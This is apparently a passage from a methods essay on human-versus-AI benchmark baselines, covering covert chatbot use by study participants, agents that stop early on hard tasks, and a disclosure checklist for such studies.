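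Unlike a solve rate, logs can show that a participant opened two pages and then was inactive for 25 minutes, but not whether the participant was thinking or daydreaming. Participants in *Mind2Web 2* set their tracker to stop after 30 minutes without activity, so shorter breaks could still count as working time.

### Participants who use AI

If participants secretly use a chatbot, the study partly measures the chatbot's performance. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on how often this happens. It matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with their records on Prolific, a platform where researchers recruit participants. ChatGPT had contributed to 1% of 712,930 submissions, with no detectable increase over more than three years.

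Although 68% of these workers had used ChatGPT at least once, the top 5% accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. Even this group used it on only about one submission in twenty, based on the published figures. The true rate could be higher, because three-quarters of the workers also used other AI services, and the researchers did not have those histories. The rate could be lower among people who use ChatGPT less often.

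A hard search benchmark may attract more AI use than the average Prolific study. Sehgal and colleagues found that AI assistance was more likely in studies with higher pay and in studies that took longer, and a half-hour search question may well have both features. Participants also had little reason to fear losing payment. Of the assisted submissions where the instructions visibly banned AI, 60 had received a payment decision, and the researchers approved all of them.

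One person can change the results of a small study a lot. On K-BrowseComp, people solved 15% of the questions and GPT-5.5 solved 43%. If one of four participants had secretly used a model with GPT-5.5's accuracy to answer every question, the human solve rate would have risen to about 22%, making the tasks look easier for people than they were.

Suspected AI use also varies by recruitment platform. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran short surveys in mid-2025 and looked for signs of AI use, such as pasted text. They suspected under 10% of participants on Prolific and over 80% on Amazon Mechanical Turk. When they asked 50 Prolific participants not to use AI, they found no suspected cases, but the comparison group of 50 had at most four, so the difference could easily be chance. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced AI use but also lowered the quality of the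 data.

Paying people for correct answers strengthens the temptation to use AI. *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 AI models on eight tasks that economists use to measure effort, such as adding numbers and decoding letters. At $0.25 per correct answer, every model would have earned more than it cost to run. For 20 attempts at a task, the average profit ranged from $2.66 to $3.92, out of a possible $5. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), participants could accept an AI's recommendation or earn a bonus by solving the problem themselves. Some chose the bonus option and then submitted the AI's answer.

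Screen recording makes it harder for participants to cheat with a chatbot, though it won't catch someone using one on their phone. Researchers also need to decide whether participants may read the AI-written summaries that some search engines show above their results.

### Agents also stop early

AI agents can also fail because they stop too early. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks, with three attempts per task in each of two harnesses. They defined a task's difficulty as one minus the average score across all models and harnesses. Successful runs took longer on harder tasks. Failed runs took longest at a difficulty of 0.7 to 0.8 and were shorter on the hardest tasks.

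Shi and colleagues suggest that agents stop sooner on the hardest tasks and keep working on slightly easier ones because those seem promising enough to continue. In the runs they inspected, GPT-5.4 tended either to solve a task quickly or to give up. GPT-5 nano, the weakest model, spent the most time on tasks it failed.

The mix of tasks in each group could also explain the pattern. An agent can answer an obscure factual question wrongly in a minute, while a failed programming task may take an hour, so the time would fall if the hardest group contained more factual questions. Many of the hardest tasks were also faulty, and neither an agent nor a person loses anything by stopping early on an impossible task. When human reviewers chose tasks for Harbor-Index, a set of 82 hard tasks from these benchmarks, they rejected about a third of the hardest candidates as broken.

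On the same puzzle, however, the models that failed in Wang's data wrote reasoning about 26% longer than the models that solved it, the opposite of the human pattern. Each model made only one scored attempt per puzzle, so some of this difference may come from weaker models writing more.

How a run ended is a poor measure of how much work went into it. In *RoboARC* (2026), which tests agents on physical puzzles with a robot, 183 of 486 failed runs ended because the agent gave up and 210 because it ran out of budget. The agents that gave up had made a median of 13 failed attempts at the step where they stopped, nearly as many as the 15 in runs that used the whole budget. By contrast, on *ScienceIDE*'s programming tasks, Claude Haiku never ran out of time, and its failed runs lasted 7.7 minutes on average, compared with 48.5 minutes for Qwen's. More time might help Qwen, but Haiku would first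 have to use more of the time it already had.

### What a study should disclose

Readers of human studies can rarely check how hard participants tried or when they stopped. In Kang and colleagues' audit of 101 vision benchmarks, only 49 had a human baseline, and 28 of those did not give the number of participants. Only one stated a time limit. Kang and colleagues point out that the studies may have been careful, but readers can't reconstruct the conditions from the reports.

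The *STREAM (ChemBio)* standard would fill some of these gaps, and it also asks how the researchers elicited people's performance. Kang and colleagues add the number of participants per question and how often they agreed. For a time-limited study of agent tasks, these requirements and the problems above suggest the following list:

1. How many people took part, how the researchers recruited and screened them, how many failed the screening, and what relevant knowledge the participants had.
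2. How the researchers chose the questions, how many people attempted each one, and how many each person attempted and in what order.
3. The time limit and the exact instructions about giving up, including any minimum time.
4. The pay, including what a participant earned for a correct answer, a wrong answer and no answer.
5. Which tools people could use, whether this included AI, and how the researchers checked.
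6. The number of correct answers, wrong answers, timeouts and early exits, with the time spent on each.
7. Any differences between the human and model tests in questions, tools, budget or scoring.

A paper can report much of this in a table with one row per attempt, listing an anonymous participant number, the question, the outcome and the time. Such a table for K-BrowseComp would let readers check whether one strong searcher found most of the nine correct answers, and whether people solved fewer questions as they tired.
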